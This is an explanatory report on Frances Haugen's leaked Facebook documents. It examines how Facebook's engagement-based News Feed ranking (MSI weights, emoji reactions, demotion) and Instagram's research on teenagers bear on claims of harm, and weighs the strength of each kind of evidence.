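# The Facebook Files and Frances Haugen's disclosures as evidence of harm from Facebook's ranking models

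## What was leaked, and what did Frances Haugen tell Congress?

The Facebook Files are a series of articles that The Wall Street Journal began publishing in September 2021, based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, had copied before she left the company that May. Many of the documents concern ranking models, the machine-learning models that help determine the order in which users see posts in the News Feed (Facebook's main stream of posts) and on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Haugen then told the US Congress that this kind of ranking harms teenagers, spreads hatred and feeds violence abroad, and that the company's leaders knew it. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, rejects her account. The journalist Karen Hao had already made some of the same charges in MIT Technology Review in March 2021.

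### How feed ranking works

A user who opens Facebook could see any of a great many posts, and the company has to put them in some order. For each candidate post, the models estimate how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Facebook gives each of these actions a weight. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

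score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The weights given to likes and comments can change which post ranks first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A post meant to start a political argument, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. It ranks first even if nobody at the company prefers arguments. If a comment is worth 3 points instead, the photograph ranks first, 0.23 to 0.17.

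Facebook can also demote a post, which means lowering its score without deleting it. If a separate model flags the political post as probable hate speech and the software halves its score to 0.225, the photograph then ranks above it. But this works only if the separate model recognises the post, which matters a good deal in Haugen's argument.

Engagement is the industry's term for what users do with posts, and engagement-based ranking orders posts mainly by how much of it each will probably produce. From January 2018, Facebook optimized the News Feed for a weighted count of interactions that it called Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI.

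In written answers published with the hearing transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Haugen described how Facebook tests changes to its ranking system in controlled experiments. Engineers give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with everyone else. They send the results to other teams, including growth and policy, whose agreement they need before launch. Those teams keep watching after launch and may switch a change off if people open the app less often or for less time. Haugen added that growth staff often undo safety changes without meaning to, because few people understand how the parts of the ranking score interact.

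### How Haugen gathered the documents

Haugen has a degree in electrical and computer engineering and a Harvard MBA. She had worked as a product manager since 2006, mostly on search and recommendation systems, at Google, Yelp and Pinterest before Facebook. She told the senators that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalised online. Her first job was lead product manager for civic misinformation, on a team that dealt with false claims in places without outside fact-checkers, which by her account meant most of the world. She later moved to counter-espionage.

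Haugen said her contact with the Journal's Jeff Horwitz began on the day Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity group, after the 2020 election, in a 2022 conference conversation transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022). She had moved to Puerto Rico, found that Facebook employees could not live there, and chose to leave the company, which gave her a deadline. In her last weeks she searched the company's internal systems far outside her own work, and opened, for instance, a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Horwitz came to Puerto Rico and asked questions. He said he never requested particular documents, though he also told her, "I was pushing you." She photographed the material page by page and estimates that at least half of it came out in a couple of weeks, according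 to *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026). *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (Axios, 2021) reported that she aimed to take "enough that no one can question that this is real".

Frances Haugen selected the documents in a hurry, when she already had a thesis and a reporter was asking her what the public would want to know. This doesn't make any document less genuine, but nobody can infer from the collection how typical a finding was of Facebook's research as a whole.

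Counts of the leaked material vary with the unit. Gizmodo, a technology news site, counts more than 1,300 documents. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received an anonymous copy of roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, according to *Introducing FBarchive*, an article republished by the investigative journalism network GIJN. The lab opened a searchable archive in October 2023. The 21,000 "documents" sometimes reported in the press are probably photographed pages.

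Haugen gave many of the documents to the Journal and used them in complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. She also gave research to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the Senate subcommittee that would hear her testimony. The Journal's first articles appeared in September without her name. The Journal published some of the Instagram documents on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press's list of the series. The next day, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the senators that the research was "not a bombshell". Haugen identified herself on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to the subcommittee on 5 October.

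The Facebook Papers, a second round of reporting on the same leak, followed later that month. Haugen's lawyers had given Congress redacted copies of the documents, and a consortium of US news organisations obtained them; CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* puts the number of organisations at 17. A group of European outlets worked from the same set (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Haugen testified again on 1 December, to a House subcommittee.

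### What each kind of document can prove

*Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the papers Gizmodo has published, and their titles show how mixed the material is. The strongest papers report controlled experiments, such as *Max Reshare Depth Experiment* and *What Happens If We Delete Ranked Feed?* These experiments assign users to the new version at random, so a difference between the groups is an effect of the change. The result holds for those users, over those weeks, on whatever the engineers chose to measure, which is usually behaviour inside the app. Such experiments are poorly suited to detecting harm to a whole society, because users in the comparison group read what users in the test group post.

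Surveys are weaker evidence of cause because they record what people report about themselves, and a teenager who blames Instagram for her mood may be wrong. The exception is a survey of both arms of an experiment, which can detect effects on feelings that click data miss. *Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout* appears from its title to be such a survey. Focus groups and interviews are good for learning what kinds of experiences people have and how they describe them, but with a few dozen participants they provide almost no evidence of how common an experience is.

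Memos, proposals and launch notes are evidence about the company more than about its users. They can show that a named team knew something by a certain date, or that an executive turned down an idea. A proposal is weak evidence that the idea would have worked, because its author has an incentive to be optimistic. Posts and comments in which employees argue with each other prove only that some employees held those views. Journalists like to quote them because they are vivid, but they are easy to mistake for findings.

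### Her argument to the Senate

Haugen first told the senators that Facebook's scoring rule favours content that provokes an extreme reaction, because such content is more likely to get the clicks, comments and reshares that the rule rewards. Likes and comments also encourage people to post more, which she said Facebook had confirmed in experiments. "I don't think Facebook ever set out to intentionally promote divisive extreme polarizing content," she said, but she added that its managers knew of this side effect and kept the system because it lengthened people's sessions.

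Haugen said Facebook's answer to the danger was to use artificial intelligence to find bad posts, then remove or demote them. She thought this could not work because, by her account of the internal research, Facebook acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech and would at best reach 10 to 20%. She said poor detection also limited a fix from the summer of 2020, when Facebook changed how it ranked posts on politics and health, because the software failed to recognise 80 to 90% of such posts and the old ranking still applied to them.

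Haugen also testified about gaps in Facebook's language coverage. A model that detects hate speech in English doesn't work in Amharic, so Facebook had to build such systems one language at a time. Her example was Ethiopia, a country of a hundred million people with, by her count, six languages, of which Facebook's safety systems covered two. She said users elsewhere were getting "a raw original dangerous version of Facebook" without knowing it, and that engagement-based ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. The language gap can be checked, but she inferred ranking's role in the violence from it and cited no experiment or study at the hearing that measured that role.

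Haugen's final claim was that Facebook's leadership knew about the harm and chose growth. Her main evidence was a decision from April 2020. Staff had given Zuckerberg a list of "soft interventions", changes that slow the spread of posts without deleting any. One was to drop downstream MSI, the part of a post's score that came from comments and shares predicted further along a chain of reshares. According to Haugen, he would not drop it, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any impact on the overall MSI figure. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked why, Haugen replied, "I don't know for certain." She and Horwitz had puzzled over the minutes, which document the decision, and their best theory about the motive was that staff bonuses depended on MSI; she stressed that this was "just our interpretation". Elsewhere in the hearing she said that Facebook makes decisions by its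 metrics, so nobody steps in. That explanation seems to fit the evidence at least as well as the bonus theory.

Much of the hearing was about children. Haugen said that engagement-based ranking on Instagram can lead a young user from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia "over a very short period of time", and that Facebook's own staff had recreated the path and confirmed it. Blumenthal's office had run a similar test with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl, which filled with posts promoting eating disorders and self-injury within about a day. His test is weaker evidence because the account began by following accounts on dieting and eating disorders, whereas Facebook's began with recipes. Both tests show that the system can do this, but not how many real teenagers it happens to, which is a question for Instagram's larger studies.

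### Her remedies

Haugen asked for two main changes to ranking. The first was to amend Section 230, the US law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. She wanted to keep that protection for posts but remove it for ranking decisions, which she said companies control completely. She predicted that Facebook would give up engagement-based ranking if it faced lawsuits over it. The second change was a chronological feed, with some demotion of spam.

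Haugen did not want the chronological feed to be merely an option, because she feared people would pick "the more addictive option". Earlier the same day, she had said it was "just not true" that users would like Facebook less without its ranking. Both claims can be true only if people reliably choose a feed they enjoy less. That may be so, but she offered little evidence for it.

Haugen's smaller proposals are easier to defend. Facebook could make people open a link before they share it. It could also disable the share button after two reshares, so that anyone further down the chain would have to copy and paste the post. She wrote that this second change alone would reduce misinformation about as much as Facebook's entire fact-checking programme. Neither change requires anyone to judge what a post says, so both work in every language. She also wanted a federal regulator with staff who could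 read the company's experiments. She opposed breaking up Facebook because each part would keep ranking posts the same way.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook first responded by questioning what Haugen knew. During the hearing, its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that she had "no direct knowledge of the topic from her work at Facebook", referring to child safety and Instagram, and Senator Blackburn read his message aloud. Afterwards, the company said in a statement quoted by Good Morning America that Haugen had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives and had testified "more than six times to not working on the subject matter in question".

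The count is accurate, since the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript has nine such answers. Four are about teenagers' mental health or child safety, where she said she knew only what she had read in documents open to any employee. The other five are about how Facebook deletes data, gets consent for research on children, and approves advertisements, and what it earns from teenagers and from user data. None is about misinformation, which had been her job, or about engagement-based ranking in general, which she had worked with for much of her career. The objection therefore weakens her as a witness on Instagram, where her word adds nothing to the studies themselves, but it doesn't weaken the studies. The point about executive meetings is stronger than it first appears, because she was relying on minutes when she told senators what Zuckerberg had decided.

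Zuckerberg responded to the substance of Haugen's testimony that evening in a letter to staff. CBS News' *Zuckerberg Says Idea That Facebook Prioritizes Profit Above Safety Is ‘Just Not True’* (2021) quotes him calling it "deeply illogical" that Facebook would push angry content for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads beside it. This partly misses Haugen's point, since she had said the effect was unintended. But her own evidence partly supports him. She told the senators that Facebook keeps a comparison group of users without the usual safety protections, and that these people use Facebook less. If toxic feeds drive people away, the company has a long-term interest in cleaning them up. Haugen answered that its managers base their decisions on short-term numbers.

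Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg denies Facebook puts profit over users' safety* reports that Zuckerberg also defended the 2018 move to MSI, saying Facebook made the change knowing people would spend less time on the site. Haugen's complaint could still hold even if that is true, because people can spend less time on the site while leaving more angry comments.

After the Facebook Papers appeared, Mark Zuckerberg changed his response and told investors of "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents" (Vanian, 2021, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*). Haugen and then the newsrooms certainly were selective, and New America's *Meta's Missteps* points out that much of the leaked material went unreported. But Facebook held the rest of the research and could have published it. When asked whether the figures on teenagers were accurate, Haugen had said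 that they matched the documents she had read, and that she could not speak for the ones Facebook had withheld.

By December she was making a more modest causal claim. Haugen (2021), in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, told the House subcommittee that "Facebook may not cause all of these problems" but "has definitely made them worse". She later told Pascual (2026), in *Frances Haugen*, "We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents," and she expects the next big legal fight to be over the AI companions that minors talk to.

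## What did the documents show about how Facebook ranked the News Feed?

Most of Haugen's case against the News Feed goes back to one change, which Facebook announced on 11 January 2018. It shifted its product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to promoting Meaningful Social Interactions. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote that the feed would now favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people".

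### Two reasons for the change

Zuckerberg's public reason for the change was well-being. He said research showed that passively consuming media, notably video, wasn't as good for people as interacting with each other, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz found another reason, which the company publicised less, in training videos and memos, and reported it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal's article on the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the posts people write about their own lives had been declining for years. The company feared that users might eventually give up on Facebook altogether.

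Someone can sincerely hold both aims. An employee argued in one of the training videos, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The aims conflict only if comments go up while the feed gets worse, and some of Facebook's data scientists soon thought this was happening.

### What a comment was worth

Facebook needed a way to count meaningful interactions, so staff gave each action a number of points. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN article on the documents, gives the values from an internal note of 21 December 2017. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then adjusted for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The Journal reports the same main values but lists an event RSVP at 30 points,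 while CNN lists it at 15.

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so "You should be in prison" would count but "Congratulations!" would not.

The staff had a little over a month to settle the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used past experiments, in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. So the weights partly reflect how well each action keeps people posting, which serves the less public aim. The weights also didn't always follow the survey. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added still got the full 30 points.

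### From points to a feed

Engineers could use MSI to measure success by adding up the points after users had reacted and checking whether a change to the product had raised the total. But a feed has to score posts before anyone reacts, so it relies on predictions. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together the formula from the leak and Facebook's public descriptions. It is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions, adjusted for the user's closeness to the poster.

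Scoring was one of several stages. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) described the sequence for Facebook in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*. The software gathers more than a thousand candidate posts, runs integrity checks on them, and uses a lightweight model to cut them to about 500. It then scores each remaining post and adjusts the order slightly so that the user doesn't get one video after another.

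Two invented posts show what the launch weights favoured. Post A is a wedding photograph and post B is an attack on a politician.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, 1 point each | 100 likes: 100 | 20 likes: 20 |
| Emoji reactions, 5 points each | 10 "love": 50 | 20 "angry": 100 |
| Significant comments, 30 points each | 2 comments: 60 | 15 comments: 450 |
| Total | 210 | 570 |
| Total with "angry" at 0 and "love" at 2 | 180 | 470 |

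Post B scores much higher, though far fewer people reacted to it. It still scores higher in the last row, which uses the emoji weights that Facebook adopted in late 2020, because most of its points come from comments. With those emoji weights, the photograph would score higher only if a comment were worth less than about 8 points.

The closeness multipliers matter more here than the emoji. If everyone who responded to post B was a stranger to its author, its score falls from 570 points to 171, and the wedding photograph scores higher under the original weights. Narayanan reads this adjustment as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family even where that reduced short-term engagement, and the arithmetic supports his reading. But the adjustment did not lower the score of a post that started a quarrel among friends.

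### The "angry" reaction

Emoji reactions attracted most of the press attention. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, The Washington Post) reports that Facebook's ranking software began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a screenshot in which an employee asks whether the weighting would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 4 likes in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to 0 and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

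The Journal's account differs slightly from the Post's. The Journal describes the 5 points only as part of the 2018 system for measuring success, while the Post says they were in the ranking software a year earlier and that Facebook lowered them in 2018. Both accounts can be right if Facebook cut the value to 4 later in 2018, because the note CNN saw set it at 5 for the first half of that year. Metz dates the final cut to around 1 October 2020, based on a staff post of 15 September that announced it in advance.

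Facebook could have changed its reaction weights sooner. Staff proposed lowering several of them in July 2019, but the worldwide version was stopped at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types," an employee wrote afterwards. When the change went ahead, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

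The "angry" emoji's effect on the ranking is less clear than headlines suggested. In a 2020 document, staff counted 429 million "angry" clicks, 11 billion "love" clicks and 63 billion likes a week. At the 2017 weights, "angry" clicks would have supplied about 2.1 billion of some 120 billion points, or less than 2%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that "love" had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted.

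Angry reactions made up a small share of all points, but posts compete with one another, so that share can still determine how the posts that worried the integrity teams rank. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Such a post with 50 likes and 50 angry reactions would get 300 points at the old weights and 50 with "angry" at zero, while the score for the wedding photographs would barely change.

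Comments remain the bigger problem. An employee had recommended the emoji change because it raised "fewer policy concerns" than trying to identify toxic comments, which was also technically hard. In 2020 Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had earned 15 points each. It also cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects this backfired, because posts that provoke comments would have risen in the ranking relative to other posts. He found no test of this in the documents, but it follows from the weights.

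### Scores with no ceiling

Haugen told the Senate that demotion fails because Facebook's software misses most bad posts. The documents describe another reason it can fail, even when the software catches them. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit, Merrill and Oremus reported. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion.

Facebook's usual demotion could cut a post's score in half. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Halving works well on a post with 400 points, which falls behind hundreds of others, but a post with a billion points keeps 500 million and stays at the top of the feed. Bringing that post down to an ordinary score would take about 21 halvings.

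The weights alone can't explain a score of a billion points. A probability is never more than 1, and even live video, which Facebook was promoting heavily, had a weight of at most 600. Some other part of the formula must have been able to grow without limit, perhaps a predicted count of reactions further down a chain of reshares. Merrill and Oremus don't identify it or report how many of these posts were harmful. Still, this is some of the firmest evidence in the leak, because it concerns how the software worked and doesn't depend on a theory about users.

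### From complaints to experiments

Publishers were the first to claim that MSI made Facebook angrier. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while the company's videos and its articles on animals struggled. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year, so it had reason to dislike the change. But Peretti also admitted that his own staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", which makes his complaint more credible, since people don't usually invent such things about themselves.

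Facebook's researchers checked his claim. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. The memo also reported the same pattern in an analysis of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is only a correlation, since outrageous articles may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking system.

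In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described what European political parties had told them about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". The researchers wrote that Spanish parties "have learnt that harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement", and they heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

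These interviews are better evidence than Peretti's email because parties in several countries described the same incentive, but they are still weak. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties that had become more hostile had a reason to blame Facebook rather than themselves. Spain had also just been through the Catalan crisis. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes of autumn 2017, before Facebook introduced MSI.

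Facebook's own data on content are stronger because they don't depend on anyone's memory. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," researchers noted, and others had found much the same for angry reactions. But this doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the preferences of users, who may simply like to share such content. Separating the two requires changing the ranking and measuring what happens.

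In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced downstream MSI, the credit for activity further along a chain of reshares, for political and health posts. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Staff then planned to test removing downstream MSI from all posts, and described the plan in an undated post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. The trial would last a month and cover most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk of violence, but not the United States. Three groups, totaling 3% of users, would each get a different measure to slow reshares, and another 1% would serve as the comparison group.

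They explain the wider test by saying that the software that recognises political posts did not have high coverage in many of these countries, which supports part of Haugen's testimony. They also credit the earlier change with "proven effects on misinformation". They claim that the other two measures, which slow fast-moving reshares and demote posts at the second reshare or beyond, affect inflammatory content as well, but they don't claim this for downstream MSI. The post is a plan and contains no results.

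Facebook's decision to cut the "angry" weight to zero provides similar evidence. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation and less "graphic violence", and were no less active. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these effects were, and Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so the "angry" cut may not explain all of the effects.

The experiments support the claim that parts of the ranking formula caused people to see more misinformation than they otherwise would have. They don't compare the 2018 News Feed with the one it replaced. The evidence for the broader claim in the Journal's headline, that Facebook "got angrier" because of MSI, is mostly the complaints and correlations. That claim is plausible given how the points worked, but the leaked evidence for it is weaker.

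### What Zuckerberg decided in April 2020

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented several fixes to Zuckerberg in April 2020. One was to extend the cut in downstream MSI beyond political and health posts. Afterwards, she wrote to colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She added that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

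Haugen described this decision to the Senate in harsher terms. She said Zuckerberg would not accept any impact on MSI, even in countries at risk of violence. Stepanov's memo said only that he would not accept a "material" impact, and the Journal reports that Facebook was already making changes in a few such countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. The memo is also Stepanov's summary of what Zuckerberg said, not a direct record. But it shows that Zuckerberg knew of a measure his staff thought would reduce misinformation, and that he made it conditional on the engagement metric. A year later Facebook (2021) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its evaluation of staff "does not turn on any single goal or metric", though a material drop in MSI would probably have been enough to stop this launch.

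Showing fewer objectionable posts sometimes made people use Facebook less. Narayanan describes a model that Facebook trained on users' judgements of which posts were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Use did not fall when Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" emoji.

### What Facebook got out of MSI

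The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. The Journal reports that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 note in which staff credit MSI with increasing the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook.

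Some staff also defended ranking itself. In a presentation of May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee called the evidence in its favour "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns it off. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (2022), in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, add that the same employee thought ranking made friendships shallower, because people can keep dull friends without seeing their posts. The reported drop in usage counts against Haugen's assurance that people would like Facebook just as much without ranking, though usage is an imperfect measure of how much people like it.

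Facebook's public defence mostly addressed the broad accusation that MSI had caused polarisation in general. *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (Fox Business, 2021) quotes a spokesperson's statement at length: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The spokesperson pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the broad accusation, but it doesn't address the data scientists' warning of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. A spokeswoman also told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook had always counted likes, comments and shares, although Zuckerberg had called it a "major change" when he announced it.

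Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, told the Journal that any optimisation gets exploited and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. In August 2021 Facebook had begun to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Backstrom said the company now felt that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects, much as his staff had been writing since 2018.

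### Ranking in 2025 and 2026

MSI was becoming less useful to Facebook well before the leak. By September 2018 the company was mixing it with more recommended video in 11 countries, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that it no longer got people to open the app more often.

Meta still uses parts of MSI. It has published an undated list of the predictions it uses most for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The top group includes how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post and how many further comments the post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. The second prediction closely resembles downstream MSI. A predicted "angry" reaction now lowers a post's position. Meta does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't repeat the kind of calculation the leak made possible.

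The name does not appear in the newer descriptions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers the same kinds of posts and lists predictions such as whether the user will scroll past a post. For posts from strangers, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predicted viewing time, likes, shares and screenshots among the main factors, but not comments.

Posts from strangers made up 36.6% of US views in the feed in the second quarter of 2026, against 20.2% for posts from friends, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which leaves out advertisements. Zuckerberg said in 2018 that he wanted people to watch less passive video, but Meta now reports increased viewing as a success. In *2026* (2026), a January article on its business, the company credits better ranking with a 7% rise in views of posts and videos on Facebook in the last quarter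 of 2025, and adds that Americans' video time grew by double digits over the year.

He told investors in early 2026 that Meta was working on merging large language models with its recommendation systems. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that since October, Facebook users have been able to tell a chatbot in plain language which interests to add to their feed or remove from it. The software now receives statements of what people want, which it could not get by counting their comments.

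## What did Instagram's research show about teenagers, and was ranking the cause?

The News Feed documents include experiments in which Facebook changed the ranking formula and measured the effects, but there are almost no such experiments for Instagram. Instagram's researchers mostly asked teenagers how they felt and whether they thought the app had made things better or worse, so their studies are good evidence of what teenagers believe but much weaker evidence of causes.

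The public first read about this research on 14 September 2021, in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021). The article's best-known quotation is a slide headline from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook's head of research replied twelve days later in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), and on 29 September the company released two of the slide decks with its own notes added. The Journal published six of the studies. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, by a group that was campaigning against a planned Instagram for children, summarises how the researchers carried them out. Five of the six dealt with well-being:

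| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *Teen Mental Health Deep Dive*, October 2019 | 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles; about 2,500 teenage users in the US and UK | Focus groups and eight follow-up calls; online survey |
| *Hard Life Moments*, November 2019 | 22,410 users aged 13 and over in six countries | Online survey |
| Body-image study, 2020 | 15 girls and young women aged 13 to 21; 10 other users | Focus group; five-day diaries, then seven interviews |
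| Study of like counts, celebrities and selfies, 2020 or 2021 | About 100,000 users in nine countries | Survey matched with records of what people saw |
| Appearance comparison, February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | Survey |

### "One in three teen girls"

This figure comes from *Hard Life Moments*. Researchers had a list of 22 problems, such as poor sleep, loneliness and dissatisfaction with one's body. They picked six at random for each user and asked whether the user had experienced each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Users who said yes to at least one then answered further questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

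The "one in three" are a third of the girls who had just reported a problem with body image. The Journal said so briefly, though Raychoudhury complained that it had not been explicit. According to Facebook's notes on the slides, fewer than 150 girls answered the body image questions. Of those, 22% said Instagram helped and 45.5% said it made no difference, which leaves about 32%, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it made things worse.

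With so few answers, chance alone could move the 32% by seven or eight points either way. It isn't certain that "worse" would be more common than "better" if Instagram asked every girl with the problem. If the two answers were equally common, a gap this wide would still turn up in about one survey in twelve. That calculation also assumes a random sample, which by Facebook's account this was not. Wells and colleagues also quote a figure of 32% from a March 2020 presentation, but this is probably the same finding, because the number and wording match so closely.

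The restriction to girls with body-image problems matters less than Facebook suggested, because such problems are common. According to Fairplay, more than half of all users in the survey reported them, and teenagers were worse affected than adults. If half of girls have the problem and a third of those blame Instagram, that is about one girl in six. About 22 million American teenagers opened the app every day.

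### Suicidal thoughts

The most alarming numbers in the Journal's article came from the survey in the *Deep Dive*. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. Fairplay's summary wrongly gives these as shares of all teenagers. Raychoudhury puts the share of all teenagers surveyed at about 1%, which would be 26 of her 2,605 respondents (1,296 in the US and 1,309 in the UK). Facebook's note on the slide gives the count as 16, or about 0.6%.

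The percentages are also too high for the group they describe. By Facebook's account, the chart left out teenagers who had experienced problems but said none of them started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. The corrected figures would be about 6 or 7% in Britain and 3% in the United States. The same chart is probably the source of the Journal's statement that more than 40% of users who felt "unattractive" said the feeling began on the app. If so, that figure should be halved too.

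### Better or worse?

Raychoudhury's main defence was that, for 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51% said better and 13% said worse. For sadness, the figures were 57% and 9%. The exception was body image. Among boys, more said better than worse for all 12 problems.

This is a fair reply to the word "toxic", but helping some girls does not undo harm to others. The favourable answers also come from the same survey question as the unfavourable ones. In its own notes, Facebook called that question "vague" and warned that the positive results are not causal either. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, had also cast doubt on research that relies on self-reports, because people misjudge how much they use social media. If he is right, girls' reports that Instagram eased their loneliness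 are no more reliable than reports that it made them hate their bodies.

Fairplay rejected the charge that the Journal had misrepresented the research, mostly by quoting the slides. Jean Twenge, a psychologist whose published work finds that social media harms some children, had already made a different argument to Wells and colleagues. She said that anyone who thinks a cigarette maker should have been truthful about lung cancer should want Facebook to be more open about depression. This argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the studies proving anything about cause. When two senators asked for the research in August 2021, Facebook sent them a six-page letter without the studies.

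The focus groups are weaker evidence than the Journal's quotations made them seem. One slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted and consistent across all groups". But the researchers had recruited the 40 participants around themes such as poor body image, depression and loneliness, except for one baseline group. The moderator's script, which Facebook quotes, also included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. The teenagers may have named Instagram before the moderator asked that question, but "unprompted" still seems too strong.

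In the *Deep Dive* survey, teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook points out that these teenagers also answered differently from others about the other parts of their lives. Their answers about Instagram probably partly reflect their mood.

Fitton, Read and Thompson, academics with no part in the dispute, assessed the slides in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (2022). They found the rigour of the research "very difficult to judge" because the slides explain little about procedure and some charts merge two survey questions without saying how. Their paper gives sample sizes of 1,221 Americans and 1,282 Britons, which differ from Raychoudhury's. They thought the main results, good and bad, were in line with earlier research.

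### The larger surveys

The February 2021 survey had a large sample, and 48% of the teenage girls in it said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram, against 33% of all users. Of the girls, 37% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. But 32% also felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram, and a survey taken at one moment can't show how many of them would have felt better without Instagram.

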